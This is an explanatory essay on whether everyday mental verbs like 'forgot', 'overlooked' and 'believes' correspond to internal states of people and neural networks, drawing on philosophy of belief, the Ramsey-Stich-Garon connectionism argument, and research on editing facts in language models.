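# Whether forgetting, overlooking and believing name internal states of brains and neural networks

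## What the question asks and the terms it needs

People explain one another's behavior with a small set of mental verbs. Ruth walked to the library for nothing because she forgot that it closes early on Fridays. Ben bought the more expensive ticket because he overlooked the cheaper one two lines below it. Carol drinks the tap water because she believes it is safe. Philosophers call this everyday practice of explaining and predicting what people do by what they believe, want, remember and forget "folk psychology". People now use the same verbs for machines. They say that a chatbot forgot an instruction, that a chess program overlooked a check, or that a language model believes Canberra is the capital of Australia.

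For each such sentence, we can ask what must be true inside the person or machine for the sentence to be true. The answer might be quite specific, for example that a trace in Ruth's brain which once carried the Friday hours has gone. Or nothing in particular may have to be true inside her, as long as she behaves in certain ways. Philosophers long argued about this with little prospect of looking inside to check. Artificial neural networks have changed that to some extent, because a researcher can read every number inside one, alter a few and watch what happens. But the numbers are not labelled, and the everyday words must be defined more clearly before anyone can look for what they name.

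### What "forgot" and "overlooked" report

Whether Ruth forgot depends partly on facts other than the state of her brain that Friday. She forgot that the library closes early only if it does close early and she once knew that it did. Even a perfect scan of her brain that afternoon would not by itself show whether she forgot the hours or never knew them. Likewise, someone can overlook a cheaper ticket only if there was one. But Carol can believe that the water is safe when it is not. A search for an inner state can therefore find only the internal part of what these words report.

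Psychologists have studied at length why people forget, but according to Frise's *Forgetting*, neither they nor philosophers have tried much to say what forgetting is. The word covers at least three failures, including loss of storage, where the system no longer holds the information, and failure of access, where the system holds the information but cannot use it for the task. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes a test that distinguishes these two. A person memorises word pairs such as bird/truck and two weeks later has no conscious recollection of most of them. The person nevertheless learns the "forgotten" pairs more easily the second time, which shows that some information about them was still stored.

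"Forgot" can also mean that a person failed to do a planned task on time. A man means to post a letter on his way home but drives past the postbox. He still had the intention stored, and if a passenger had asked him at any point whether he had an errand to run, he would have mentioned the letter. But the intention did not come to mind unprompted when he needed it. Psychologists call memory for such intentions prospective memory.

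Failures of storage and failures of access are hard to tell apart from the outside. If any cue prompts the right answer, the information was still stored, unless the answer was a lucky guess, but even a hundred failed cues don't rule out that another would have worked.

To overlook something is to leave it out of consideration although the information was available. Ben had the list of fares in front of him. If the list had left out the cheaper fare and he had no other way of learning of it, he would have been ignorant of it. If he had read the line and seen that the cheaper ticket was not valid in the evening, he would have considered the fare and rejected it. He buys the same ticket in all three cases, so the purchase alone does not show which of them occurred. It is also not always clear what counts as available. A fare two lines down the list does, but a fare in a footnote on page four,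 or in an email from last spring, is more doubtful.

### Attitudes, active and standing

Believing is what philosophers call a propositional attitude, a mental state directed at a claim that can be true or false. Such states have the standard form "S A that P", where S is a subject, A an attitude and P a proposition. If Carol believes that the water is safe, her neighbour doubts it and her landlord hopes so, they have three attitudes to one proposition. The philosopher Chalmers (2025) argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that an interpreter needs to identify both the attitude and the proposition. Suppose that someone finds the concepts *kill* and *humans* active in an AI system. The system might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Even someone who knew the whole proposition would not know whether the system had it as a goal,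 took it to be a fact or merely supposed it for the sake of an inference.

Attitudes also differ in whether they are active. Carol has a dispositional belief that the water is safe, which she holds even while asleep, much as a runner who can run a six-minute mile still has that ability while sitting in a chair. When she looks at the glass and thinks that the water is fine, she makes an occurrent judgment, which is an attitude active at that moment. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025) point out in *Belief* that some dispositional beliefs are easier to access than others, and that different prompts call up different ones. When forgetting is a failure of access, the dispositional belief may remain even though the person doesn't make the occurrent judgment. It is harder to say whether Ruth still believes that the library closes early as she walks towards its locked doors, and some philosophers would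 place her somewhere between believing it and not believing it.

### What a neural network holds

An artificial neural network is a large calculation made up of simple units. Each unit takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed curve to get its activation. For example, if a unit receives 1 and 0.5 over connections with weights 0.8 and −0.4, the sum is 0.6, and the logistic function, a common S-shaped curve, gives an activation of about 0.65. Designers decide in advance what the input and output units stand for. The units in between are called hidden units, and researchers have to find out what their activations stand for, if anything.

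Nobody sets the weights by hand. They usually start as random numbers. A training program feeds in an example, compares the network's output with the desired output and computes an error *E*. It then works out, for every weight *w*, how *E* would change if *w* grew slightly, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

*w*(new) = *w*(old) − *η* · ∂*E*/∂*w*

Here *η* is a small number that sets the step size. The program repeats this over many examples. A language model is a network that learns to continue text. Its desired output is the next word or fragment of a word, and it often has billions of weights. Each example typically changes many weights at once, so the final value of any one weight depends on many examples.

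A neural network's weights are numbers that normally stay fixed after training. The network computes new activations for each input.

To find out what information the activations carry, researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that reads one piece of information from them. To test for whether a statement is true, for example, they run the network on hundreds of statements that they have labelled true or false and record the list of activations **h** at one stage of the computation. They then fit a formula such as *p* = σ(**v**·**h** + *c*), where *p* is the estimated probability that the statement is true, σ is the logistic curve, and the fitting adjusts **v** and *c*. Finally, they test the formula on statements that they kept out of the fitting. If it does well, the activations carry the information in a form that a simple formula can pick up, but this doesn't show whether the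 network uses the information.

Chalmers suggests, roughly, that occurrent attitudes lie in the activations and dispositional ones in the weights. This fits the simple case well: training changes the weights, the change has no effect until a question about Australia comes in, and the activations then carry something about Canberra. It fits less well when a user tells a language model, at the start of a long conversation, that the library closes early on Fridays. The weights don't change. If the model can still answer correctly forty messages later, it does so using numbers computed from the user's words, which looks like a standing belief held outside the weights. Even a belief held in the weights may share those weights with other beliefs.

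One may object that a network cannot have beliefs because belief is a mental state and a network has no mind. Chalmers avoids this dispute by using a broader category, generalized propositional attitudes, which a system can have whether or not it has a mind. For example, a thermostat plausibly represents that the room is at 60 degrees and aims for 70, and he counts both states as generalized propositional attitudes. This doesn't settle the question about inner states, because one can still ask what in the system a generalized attitude corresponds to.

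### Three things that "mapping" could mean

The question of whether everyday attributions map onto a system's internal states can mean several things, and people who seem to disagree may be answering different questions.

On the most demanding reading, every true attribution has its own discrete state. Carol has one item for the tap water and another for the capital of Australia, and a sufficiently fine instrument could remove one without affecting the other. Propositional modularity, the claim that beliefs are functionally discrete, have meanings and individually cause other beliefs and behaviour, describes a mapping of this kind. An obvious difficulty is that Carol believes there are fewer than 9 planets, fewer than 10, fewer than 11, and so on without end, and she cannot have a separate item for each. The usual reply, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief,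 is that she explicitly stores only that there are eight, and implicitly believes the rest because she could swiftly derive it. This reply works, but because swiftness comes in degrees, it blurs the line between what she implicitly believes and what she could merely work out.

A less demanding reading requires only that some state fill a causal role. This is the idea behind functionalism, which defines a mental state by what typically causes it and what it typically causes. Looking at a red shirt in good light typically causes the belief that the shirt is red. That belief, together with a wish to wear red, leads a person to reach for the shirt, and a sincere person who has it will say the shirt is red if asked. Similarly, a hard drive may be plastic or steel and may work by magnetism or by laser, as long as it stores and returns data for a computer. The state that fills the role of a belief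 could be one compact item or could be spread across thousands of weights, each of which helps to fill many other roles. Even if it were spread out, the belief would still be a state of the system, though nobody could remove it without affecting those other roles.

The least demanding reading requires only a pattern in behaviour, with no particular inner state behind it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett discussed a chess program that nearly always tries to get its queen out early, although its code contains no such rule, nor any rule from which the tendency readily follows. The tendency is still real, and an opponent can exploit it. A belief might be real in the way that the equator is. There is no stripe on the ground in the Congo, but it is true that the country lies on the equator.

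Each reading requires different evidence. To establish a discrete state, a researcher would want to change one belief and find that other beliefs stay the same, except where they follow from the change. To establish a filled role, it would be enough to trace how the relevant inputs lead to the relevant behaviour through some set of numbers, however spread out. A researcher could establish a pattern without examining the system's internal workings.

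### Four views of what a belief is

There is a long-standing dispute about which of these mappings belief requires, and it extends to AI research. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states that no theory of belief is universally accepted.

Representationalists hold that to believe something is to have an internal representation with that content playing the right role. This view requires at least a filled role. The philosopher Jerry Fodor's version, in which beliefs are sentences in an inner language of thought, comes close to requiring a discrete state for each explicit belief as well. Other representationalists liken beliefs to a map, which can represent many facts without a separate item for each. Moving a mountain north on the map, for example, also changes its distance from the coast and its direction from the oasis.

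Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act, think and feel in the ways characteristic of that belief. Anything with this pattern of dispositions has the belief, whatever its internal structure. If an alien worked as a tax lawyer and filed every return on time, dispositionalists would credit him with beliefs about the filing deadline without needing to know what was in his head. Most present-day dispositionalists include private thoughts and feelings in the pattern, so they can say that a Muscovite who silently condemned Stalin's purges in 1937 believed the purges were wrong.

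Interpretationists hold that a system has a belief if attributing it is part of the best way of predicting and making sense of the system's behaviour. They too require only a pattern, which they limit to behaviour that an outside observer could interpret. Some of them accept that two incompatible interpretations may do equally well, and that there may then be no fact about which is right. On this view, language models can qualify as having beliefs without anyone examining their internals, and *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that highly capable ones behave coherently enough for their behaviour to be predicted by attributing beliefs to them. Mandelbaum and Ballarini group interpretationists with dispositionalists and compare their idea of belief to a personality trait. Just as no single inner state makes a person extraverted, none need make her believe that tap water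 is safe.

Eliminativists hold that beliefs and other propositional attitudes do not exist. They take the everyday concept to require inner states with certain causes, effects and meanings, and they expect science to find nothing that comes close. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* illustrates this with demons, which were dropped because nothing in the modern account of mental disorder resembles them. Physicists, by contrast, revised their idea of light drastically but still hold that light exists. The entry also describes a milder outcome, kind dissolution, in which a word picks out real things that do not form one scientific kind. Weeds exist, for example, but botany has no use for the category. Forgetting looks like a better candidate for dissolution than for elimination, because losing stored information, failing to retrieve it and forgetting to run an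 errand all happen, but they may have little in common beyond the word.

### What it would take for folk psychology to be false

Eliminativists usually argue that "belief" and "desire" are terms of a common-sense theory, folk psychology; that this theory is badly wrong; that a mature science will therefore not mention beliefs; and that beliefs therefore do not exist. Most critics have attacked the claim that the theory is wrong. Stich and Ravenscroft (1994), in *What is folk psychology?*, challenged the first claim instead, asking what the theory is supposed to be. In a 1983 book, Stich had himself made the case against belief.

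Stich and Ravenscroft found that the name "folk psychology" is used for two quite different things. It may be the set of platitudes that nearly everyone accepts on hearing them, which they called the external reading. One such platitude is that a person at a bar who wants a beer, and has no stronger desire that conflicts with ordering one, will typically order one. Or it may be whatever knowledge structure inside people's heads enables them to predict and explain each other, which they called the internal reading. Ravenscroft's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* calls these the platitude approach and the mindreading approach.

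An eliminativist who adopts the internal reading has to assume that people have an inner theory that could be false, and they may not have one. The inner structure could consist wholly of rules for predicting what a person will do next from what one sees them do. Such rules can work well or badly, like instructions for tying a shoelace, but they contain no claims that could be true or false. The structure could also be a neural network whose stored information has no single well-motivated translation into sentences, in which case it would not be true or false either. Or people may predict others by imagining themselves in the same position and seeing what they would decide, in which case there is no inner theory at all.

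The external reading does supply a target, because platitudes can be false. Stich and Ravenscroft add that the target may not be unique, since there may be several equally simple ways to turn the platitudes into a theory, and that the result may have little to do with how people actually predict one another. Discoveries about how a brain or a network stores information count against this theory only if they contradict something in it. Almost everyone will agree with the remark about the beer, but it is much less clear that agreeing commits them to each belief being a separate item in the head. An argument from the inner workings of networks to the conclusion that beliefs don't exist needs that commitment.

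## One forgotten fact and a network that stores sixteen

Henry wakes from a nap having completely forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, but he has forgotten nothing else. Most people can make sense of this story. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) took that as evidence that folk psychology treats each belief as a separate item in the head. They built a small neural network in which, they argued, nothing corresponds to such items. They concluded that if human memory works the same way, nobody has beliefs.

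### What the everyday stories commit people to

Ramsey and colleagues ascribed to folk psychology a commitment to propositional modularity, and Henry's nap illustrates one part of it, discreteness. They meant that a person who already knows about cars, keys and refrigerators can gain or lose Henry's belief about the keys while keeping their other beliefs. They did not mean that someone could acquire the belief without that background knowledge.

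Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, tells a version of the story in which Henry forgets that he has unplugged the phone. He has then also forgotten that he unplugged something, and that nobody can reach him by phone. People count these as different beliefs, so strictly speaking Henry cannot lose only one. A more careful version would have him lose one belief along with whatever depended on it.

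Two further stories are about causes. In the first, Alice went to her office. She wanted to send some e-mail and believed she could do it there, but she also wanted to talk to her research assistant and believed he would be in. According to folk psychology, she may have gone only because she wanted to talk to him, even though her wish to send e-mail would have been enough to make her go if he had been away.

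Inspector Clouseau's case has the same structure but involves an inference instead of an action. The butler says he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train is out of service, and he infers that the butler is lying. He may have relied on his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both. People assume there is normally a fact about which beliefs he relied on, even if nobody can find it out.

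Folk psychology also sorts people by what they believe. People who believe that snow in the mountains will delay the train will typically come to believe that the train will be late when they learn that there is snow. Philosophers call "believes that the train will be late" a projectable term because it can be used in rough laws about people who may otherwise have little in common.

Most psychological models of memory before the 1980s were consistent with all this. In a semantic network, for example, each stored proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts involved. A modeller can delete the node for "cats have paws" without changing anything else, and can check whether a particular search of memory activated that node.

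### Sixteen sentences in seventy-three numbers

Ramsey and colleagues trained a network, which they called Network A, to judge sixteen sentences about dogs, cats and fish. Ten were true, such as "dogs have fur" and "fish have gills", and six were false, such as "fish have fleas". The network had sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit. That makes 68 weights and five biases, a bias being an adjustable number that a unit adds to its weighted sum. Each sentence went in as a string of sixteen ones and zeros, eight for the animal and eight for the feature:

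| Sentence | Animal | Feature |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs have paws | 11000011 | 00110011 |
| Cats have paws | 11001100 | 00110011 |
| Dogs have legs | 11000011 | 00111100 |
| Cats have legs | 11001100 | 00111100 |

An output near 1 counted as "true" and one near 0 as "false". Training stopped when the network consistently gave more than 0.9 for every true sentence and less than 0.1 for every false one. The trained network also classified two sentences that were not among the sixteen, "cats have legs" as true and "cats have scales" as false.

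Ramsey and colleagues then trained Network B in the same way on the same sentences plus a seventeenth, "fish have eggs". In a semantic network, storing this fact would add one node. Networks A and B differed in many places, and no single difference encoded the added fact.

This comparison is weaker than it looks because Network B was trained separately, not by training Network A further. Training usually starts from random weights, so even two networks trained on the same sixteen sentences would normally differ throughout. To find out what learning a seventeenth fact does, one would have to teach that fact to Network A.

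### From the network to the conclusion

The argument can be set out as follows.

1. Folk psychology is a theory, and beliefs are among the things it posits.
2. It is committed to propositional modularity, so there is usually a fact about whether a given belief played a part in a given inference or action.
3. In a network like A, no distinct part represents a particular proposition. Many weights contribute to every answer, and each weight helps to encode many propositions.
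4. It therefore makes no sense to ask of such a network whether its representation of one proposition was active while its representation of another was idle.
5. So the network contains nothing with which a belief could plausibly be identified.
6. Therefore, if networks of this kind turn out to be the best account of human belief and memory, there are no beliefs.

Networks "of this kind" have to meet three conditions. They spread their information widely over weights and biases, their individual hidden units do not stand for anything easily named, and they are meant as accounts of thinking itself, not of the hardware on which some more orderly, sentence-like system runs. If a network described only the hardware, beliefs could still be found in the orderly system.

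Moving from the fifth step to the sixth takes some judgment. Physicists drastically changed their account of light without concluding that light doesn't exist, and the same might happen with beliefs. Ramsey and colleagues thought that beliefs would instead turn out not to exist, like caloric, the elastic fluid once thought to make things hot. They admitted that there is no general rule for telling the two sorts of case apart.

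The conclusion is also conditional. They offered no argument that human memory works like Network A, and said that it was too early to tell. A reader who finds it absurd to deny that people have beliefs can accept every step and conclude that human memory does not work that way. The conditional also survives the objections that their network was a toy that would never scale up to thousands of facts, and that Henry can learn where the keys are from a single remark while a network needs retraining. If such objections succeed, human memory does not work like Network A, so the conditional still holds but has no consequences for Henry.

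A related and more serious objection is that even if networks like Network A contain no beliefs, a network that could do what people do might still contain them. Activity in Network A runs only forwards, from input to output, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on connectionism reports the criticism that such networks are too weak to explain even short-term memory.

### Why a change to one fact spreads

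How far can a network forget one thing at a time? The simplest case is a network with no hidden units, whose output is just the weighted sum *y* = **w**·**x**. Let *e* be the desired output minus the actual one, and take half its square as the error to be reduced. That error falls fastest when the weights move in the direction of the input, so the learning step described earlier becomes

Δ**w** = *η* *e* **x**

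where *η* is the learning rate. The output for some other input **z** then changes by

Δ**w**·**z** = *η* *e* (**x**·**z**)

which is the rate times the error times the dot product of the two inputs. (To get a dot product, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results.)

Suppose one fact has the input (1, 0, 1) and another has (0, 1, 1), the rate is 0.5, and the error on the first fact is 1. Training on the first fact changes the weights by (0.5, 0, 0.5). The output for the first fact rises by 0.5 × 2 = 1.0, which removes the error. The output for the second fact also rises, by 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, although it wasn't part of this training step. The output for an input such as (0, 1, 0) doesn't change, because its dot product with the first input is zero. Such inputs are called orthogonal. Unlearning works the same way with the sign reversed, so an ordinary learning step can erase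 one fact alone only if its input is orthogonal to the inputs of all the others. When training on new material damages much of the old, engineers call this catastrophic forgetting.

A better-chosen step, changing the weights by (2/3, −1/3, 1/3), still raises the output for the first fact by 1 but leaves the output for the second unchanged, because −1/3 + 1/3 = 0. This step changes all three weights, including the one that both facts use. In a network of this simple type, a step can change one fact's output without affecting the others whenever the input for that fact is not a weighted sum of the inputs for the others. A network with three weights can keep at most three facts independent in this way.

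Ramsey and colleagues chose codes that leave the seventeen sentences little independence from one another. The first two input units are on for every animal, so no two of the codes are orthogonal. The code for "dogs have fur" also equals the code for "dogs have paws" plus the code for "cats have fur" minus the code for "cats have paws". If a network without hidden units kept its outputs for the other three sentences, it could not change its output for "dogs have fur".

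The same arithmetic helps explain why Network A accepted "cats have legs". As the table shows, the code for that sentence is the code for "dogs have legs" plus the code for "cats have paws" minus the code for "dogs have paws". A network without hidden units that gave an output of 1 for each of those three sentences would have to give 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 for "cats have legs". So the arithmetic that lets the network extend its knowledge to cats' legs also keeps it from forgetting only that dogs have fur.

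One can reach "cats have legs" equally well through paws, fur or fleas. As in Clouseau's case, nothing in the weights shows which of these routes the network took. Here Ramsey and colleagues seem to be right that the question of which route it took has no answer.

Each of the four hidden units adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum through a curve. The arithmetic above holds exactly for the sum, but only roughly after the curve. Network A needs the curve because the codes for the true sentences "dogs have legs" and "fish have scales" have the same total as the codes for the false sentences "dogs have scales" and "fish have legs", and a plain weighted sum would have to give both pairs the same total output. Since the arithmetic is only approximate after the curve, the codes alone do not prove that Network A could never lose "dogs have fur" by itself.

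### Looking for beliefs inside the network

Ramsey and colleagues considered whether the network might contain the beliefs in a form that is hard to see. A computer can scatter the parts of a sentence over many memory addresses, where nobody inspecting them would notice it, but someone who knew the system could still erase that sentence and no other. They conceded that a hidden scheme like this would seriously undermine their argument, but thought it was up to their critics to show that one was likely.

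Dispositional beliefs last much longer than patterns of activation in the hidden units, which are one candidate for the network's beliefs. When Network A receives "dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, and they keep this pattern only while the sentence is going in. A person can believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials. People also hold countless such beliefs at the same time, while the network has at most one pattern at any moment.

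A better candidate is the network's lasting disposition to produce that pattern when it receives the sentence. Network A has all such dispositions at once, whatever its units are doing. Ramsey and colleagues replied that these are the wrong kind of lasting state. They argued that because the same weights underlie all the dispositions, nobody can say that the one about the hotel was active today while the one about the train was not.

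This reply applies much more to Clouseau than to Henry. The three-weight example shows that dispositions may be lost separately even when they share every weight.

### Which cause was at work

The philosopher Andy Clark proposed a way to tell which single beliefs caused an action, even when beliefs are stored thoroughly mixed together. According to Stich's *Do True Believers Exist?*, Clark's proposal is that a belief caused an action if the agent would not have acted without it. For example, someone sees a car crash and dials 999. She would not have dialled if she hadn't believed there had been a crash, but she would still have dialled if she hadn't believed that cats have fur. Of these two beliefs, only the one about the crash caused her to dial, wherever in the system each is stored.

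Stich replied with the example of Clouseau. Suppose that Clouseau's belief about the train led him to his conclusion and his belief about the hotel played no part. If he had lacked the belief about the train, he might well have remembered the hotel and reached the same conclusion. Clark's test would then give the wrong result that the belief about the train played no part. Stich added that such cases are common, because people often have several sufficient reasons for what they conclude or do.

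The answer is correct, but backup causes are a problem for "would not have happened without it" tests in general, including in cases about broken windows and house fires, and not just for networks. A more specific problem for Clark's test is that someone has to say what the network would be like without the one belief. Retraining it on the other fifteen sentences might change every weight. A targeted change like the one in the three-weight example would be a fairer comparison, where one exists.

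In *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, Forster and Saidel (1994) challenged an assumption they found in the argument, that whenever the units and connections that encode one representation are active, every other representation encoded in them is active too. They offered a network as a counterexample. Egan describes it as a very simple network in which one can add or delete a single representation even though it is spread out. The rejoinder was that none of the network's truly distributed features act separately.

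The critics have the better case on adding and deleting, at least. The change (2/3, −1/3, 1/3) alters every weight but affects only one fact. It is harder to show that one spread-out representation can be active while another in the same weights is idle. That distinction is hard to draw in a network that takes in one sentence and returns one number. In a larger network that works in stages, information about the hotel might appear in the activations on one occasion and not on another, even though the weights hold it throughout.

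Ramsey has since moved in the opposite direction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued in 2007 that such networks contain no inner representations.

### What common sense leaves open

Other critics accept the description of the network but deny that it conflicts with folk psychology. Egan points out that a proposition's representation can have effects even if no distinct part of the network stores it. To rule this out, Ramsey and colleagues would have to show that spread-out representations have no effects, which they did not try to do.

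She also argues that something can be discrete at one level of description and scattered at the level below. Geneticists say that a particular gene causes sickle-cell anaemia. They are not refuted if the gene's chemical structure is of no special interest to a biochemist and has no separate role in biochemical laws. On her view, beliefs in folk psychology are internal states that have meanings and cause behaviour, whatever they are made of. Children can explain people's behaviour by their beliefs at about six, and there is no evidence that they have any view about how those beliefs are stored. An account of how networks store information could then supplement folk psychology without competing with it.

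Egan's version can still be false. If Martian scientists moved people's limbs and lips by remote control, people's behaviour would not come from their own beliefs, however well we could predict it by attributing beliefs to them.

This shows that a belief need not be a single compact item. It helps less with the Clouseau case. If his belief about the train was active and his belief about the hotel was not, then something must have differed between that occasion and one when the reverse was true. The difference may be scattered and chemically unremarkable, but a system with no difference of any kind would not fit the everyday account.

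Bogdan, in *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology*, doubts that folk psychology has any such implications for design. He argues that it may be committed only to there being some machinery or other that makes its claims true, in which case no discovery about networks refutes it. Such a discovery could refute a specific design, but reading one into folk psychology misdescribes it. He adds that introspection does not help to establish a design, because his own spontaneous thinking seems to him a diffuse and anarchic run of associations, which would favour networks if it were evidence about machinery.

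Bogdan is persuasive about his main target, grammar-like structure in the head. People who ask whether Clouseau relied on his belief about the train or his belief about the hotel are not thinking about the form of mental sentences. But they do expect an answer, and they would be puzzled to hear that the two beliefs always act together. They assume something less specific than a design but more specific than "some machinery or other", so his dilemma does not quite cover it.

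### A belief that fades with its neighbours

Beliefs are not always as separable as they seem in Henry's case. In his 1983 book, Stich described an elderly woman, Mrs T, who had been shocked in her youth by the assassination of President McKinley and had often spoken of it. Late in life she gradually lost her memory. Shortly before her death she could still say, when asked, that McKinley had been assassinated, but she could not say whether he was alive or dead, what an assassination was, or whether people who are assassinated die.

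Few people would say that by then she believed McKinley had been assassinated, though a store of sentences in her head might still have contained that one intact. She had lost the surrounding knowledge that gave the sentence its point. Because she lost that knowledge gradually, there was probably no single day on which she stopped believing that he had been assassinated.

Corbí (1993), in *Classical and Connectionist Models*, objects to Ramsey and colleagues on similar grounds. He argues that everyday explanations treat beliefs as partly dependent on one another, which still leaves room for some discreteness. Ramsey and colleagues had allowed for background knowledge, so the case of Mrs T does not refute them, but it does lower the standard a network has to meet. Folk psychology never required that a fact could survive the loss of all related facts. A network in which related facts weaken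 together resembles Mrs T more closely in that respect than a list of sentences would.

### Editing one fact in a language model

Researchers can now try to do to a language model what the nap did to Henry. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng and colleagues (2022) gave a model the start of a sentence it would normally complete correctly, such as one about the Space Needle that ends in "Seattle". They added random noise to the model's encoding of the name until the model no longer gave the right answer. Then they restored the original activations one place at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. Restoring activations in the middle layers, at the last fragment of the name, had an especially large effect.

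They went on to change one table of weights in that region so that the model gave a different answer, for example placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They treated the table as a linear memory, much like the small network above. Let **k**\* be the activations that identify the edited subject and **k** those for some other subject. The edit then changes the table's output for the other subject in proportion to

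**k**\*ᵀ *C*⁻¹ **k**

where *C* records how such activations vary together in ordinary text. This is again a dot product, reweighted so that common overlaps count for less. Interference between facts therefore remains, but it is smaller than with a plain learning step.

Changing a single answer by editing a network does not show that researchers have found a single item, or that the fact was stored where they made the edit. Hase and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared how strongly the tracing method pointed to a layer with how well an edit at that layer worked, and found almost no relationship between the two. An edit can evidently override a fact from a place where the fact does not seem to be stored.

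Edits also go wrong by changing too little. If the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, it is not in France, and a visitor at the Louvre can't walk to it. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen et al., 2023) found that the editing methods of the time often failed to update facts that followed from the change. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. A model that places the tower in Rome but still gives walking directions to it from the Louvre is in something like Mrs T's condition, since it produces the sentence without much of what would make that sentence express a belief.

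Later work protects unrelated facts better. *AlphaEdit* (Fang and colleagues, 2025) starts from a planned weight change and removes the part that would disturb the outputs for a large sample of existing knowledge. The three-weight example used the same idea to leave the second fact alone. In a real model the protection is approximate, because the sample leaves few directions completely free, but Fang and colleagues reported that models kept their general abilities much better over thousands of edits. The weight change is spread over whole tables of numbers but is meant to alter a single fact, a combination Egan said was possible.

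However, published success rates may overstate how well the edits work. Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, noticed that standard tests gave the edited model the correct earlier words of the answer as it produced the later ones. When the models had to write the whole answer themselves, as they do in ordinary use, the edits succeeded much less often.

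## The driver who forgets that the bridge is closed

Ben learns from an email that the bridge he takes to work will be closed for a month, and he sees at once that he needs another route. The next morning he drives the old way anyway and remembers the email only when he sees the bridge. He does the same thing the day after. He also forgets to allow extra time for the journey, and he talks his wife into collecting the dry cleaning without considering that his new route goes past the cleaner's.

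In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel uses Ben to ask what people believe when their sincere judgments conflict with their behaviour. Henry's nap made him lose his belief about the car keys. Ben's lapse is harder to describe, because at breakfast he could have told anyone who asked that the bridge was closed.

### What he forgot and what he overlooked

Ben forgot that the bridge was closed, and this was a failure of access. He still remembers the email, which he couldn't have learned about from looking at the bridge. Knowing about the closure wouldn't be enough to show that he had kept the memory, since seeing the closed bridge could have taught him about it again.

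Ben overlooked the dry cleaner. He knew where the shop was and could have worked out which streets he would now be using, but he may never have connected the two. In that case he never had a memory that the new route passes the cleaner's, so he could not have lost it or failed to retrieve it. Someone who searched his brain for that fact would find no trace of it, just as they would find none in a driver who had never heard of the shop. It counts as an oversight because Ben had everything he needed to work it out.

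Ben may have planned the chores around the old route because the closure didn't come to mind, in which case one failure of access explains both the forgetting and the oversight. Or he may have been thinking about the detour without picturing what it went past. A reminder that the bridge is closed would help only in the first case. Schwitzgebel seems to have that case in mind, since he counts Ben's judgment about whether the cleaner's is out of his way as evidence against his believing that the bridge is closed.

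Schwitzgebel sets out five answers to the question of whether Ben, on his way to the bridge, believes that it is closed, and attributes four of them to other philosophers. He warns that none of these philosophers discussed exactly his cases, and that they might not want to extend their views to every case. Some of the arguments were made with prejudice in mind. His own main example is Juliet, a professor who sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent but is more surprised when a black student says something clever than when a white student does.

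### He believes that it is closed

Aaron Zimmerman's example is the closest to Ben's. Someone absent-mindedly takes the rubbish to the place where the bin used to be. As Schwitzgebel reports the argument, it would be wrong to belittle this person as ignorant or to try to convince them that the bin has moved, though either would be reasonable if they really believed it was still there. Ben's passenger doesn't need to produce evidence either, and can just say "the bridge!"

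Schwitzgebel replies that other reactions support the opposite conclusion. Ben can criticise himself for stupidly thinking that the bridge was still open, and a friend can remind him of the evidence he is neglecting. The fact that a reminder is enough shows that Ben still has the information, which nobody disputes. It doesn't show that having the information amounts to believing it, so it also supports Zimmerman less than it seems to.

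If Ben believes that the bridge is closed, something other than that belief must have guided his driving. In *Alief and Belief*, Gendler (2007) proposed a state that could do this, called an alief, which is a bundle of associated thoughts, feelings and impulses set off by something in a person's surroundings or mind. An alief triggers behaviour directly, whereas a belief leads to action only together with a desire. Gendler's best-known example is a visitor who trembles on a glass platform over the Grand Canyon despite being fully convinced that it will hold. On this account, Ben believes that the bridge is closed, but the familiar road sets off an alief that keeps him driving along it.

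Gendler's main argument is that beliefs, unlike aliefs, change at once when the evidence changes. Ben's judgment about the bridge changed as soon as he read the email, but his driving stayed the same. Schwitzgebel thinks she exaggerates the contrast. When he starts parking in a new lot, the direction he walks when he leaves the office changes too, sometimes instantly and without further thought. Marley-Payne, in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, adds that what people say can also respond slowly to evidence, or not at all. A student may have to read a conclusive proof several times before he accepts the theorem. A baseball fielder who has seen the ball hit can run to where it will land, but cannot say where that is.

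Ben's chores are also a problem for alief. Trembling on a glass platform is a narrow reaction, since the visitor doesn't also make plans as if the glass will break. Schwitzgebel agrees that such a visitor believes the glass is solid. But Ben planned his time and errands as if the bridge were open, and an association between a road and a way of driving doesn't explain that. In *Believe It or Not*, Thompson (2016) doubts that psychology needs a new kind of state here. He argues that a conflict between what someone professes and what they implicitly believe isn't mysterious enough to require one, and that similar reasoning would justify adding many more.

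### He believes that it is open

On David Hunter's account, to believe something is to be disposed to act and react in ways that would achieve one's goals if it were true. Driving to the bridge would get Ben to work if it were open. A colleague trying to predict when Ben will arrive would do well to treat him as believing the bridge is open. Hunter allows that people can judge their own beliefs to be false, and compares this with a smoker who wants a cigarette but disowns the desire.

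Schwitzgebel finds this view attractive, especially for Juliet, because how she treats her students matters more to them than what she says in debates. But he objects that it leaves out what people would say on reflection and which side they would take in an argument, which are also part of believing. The view also fits Ben less well than it fits Juliet. She may know about her prejudice and still be unable to get rid of it, whereas Ben would turn the car round as soon as anyone mentioned the bridge.

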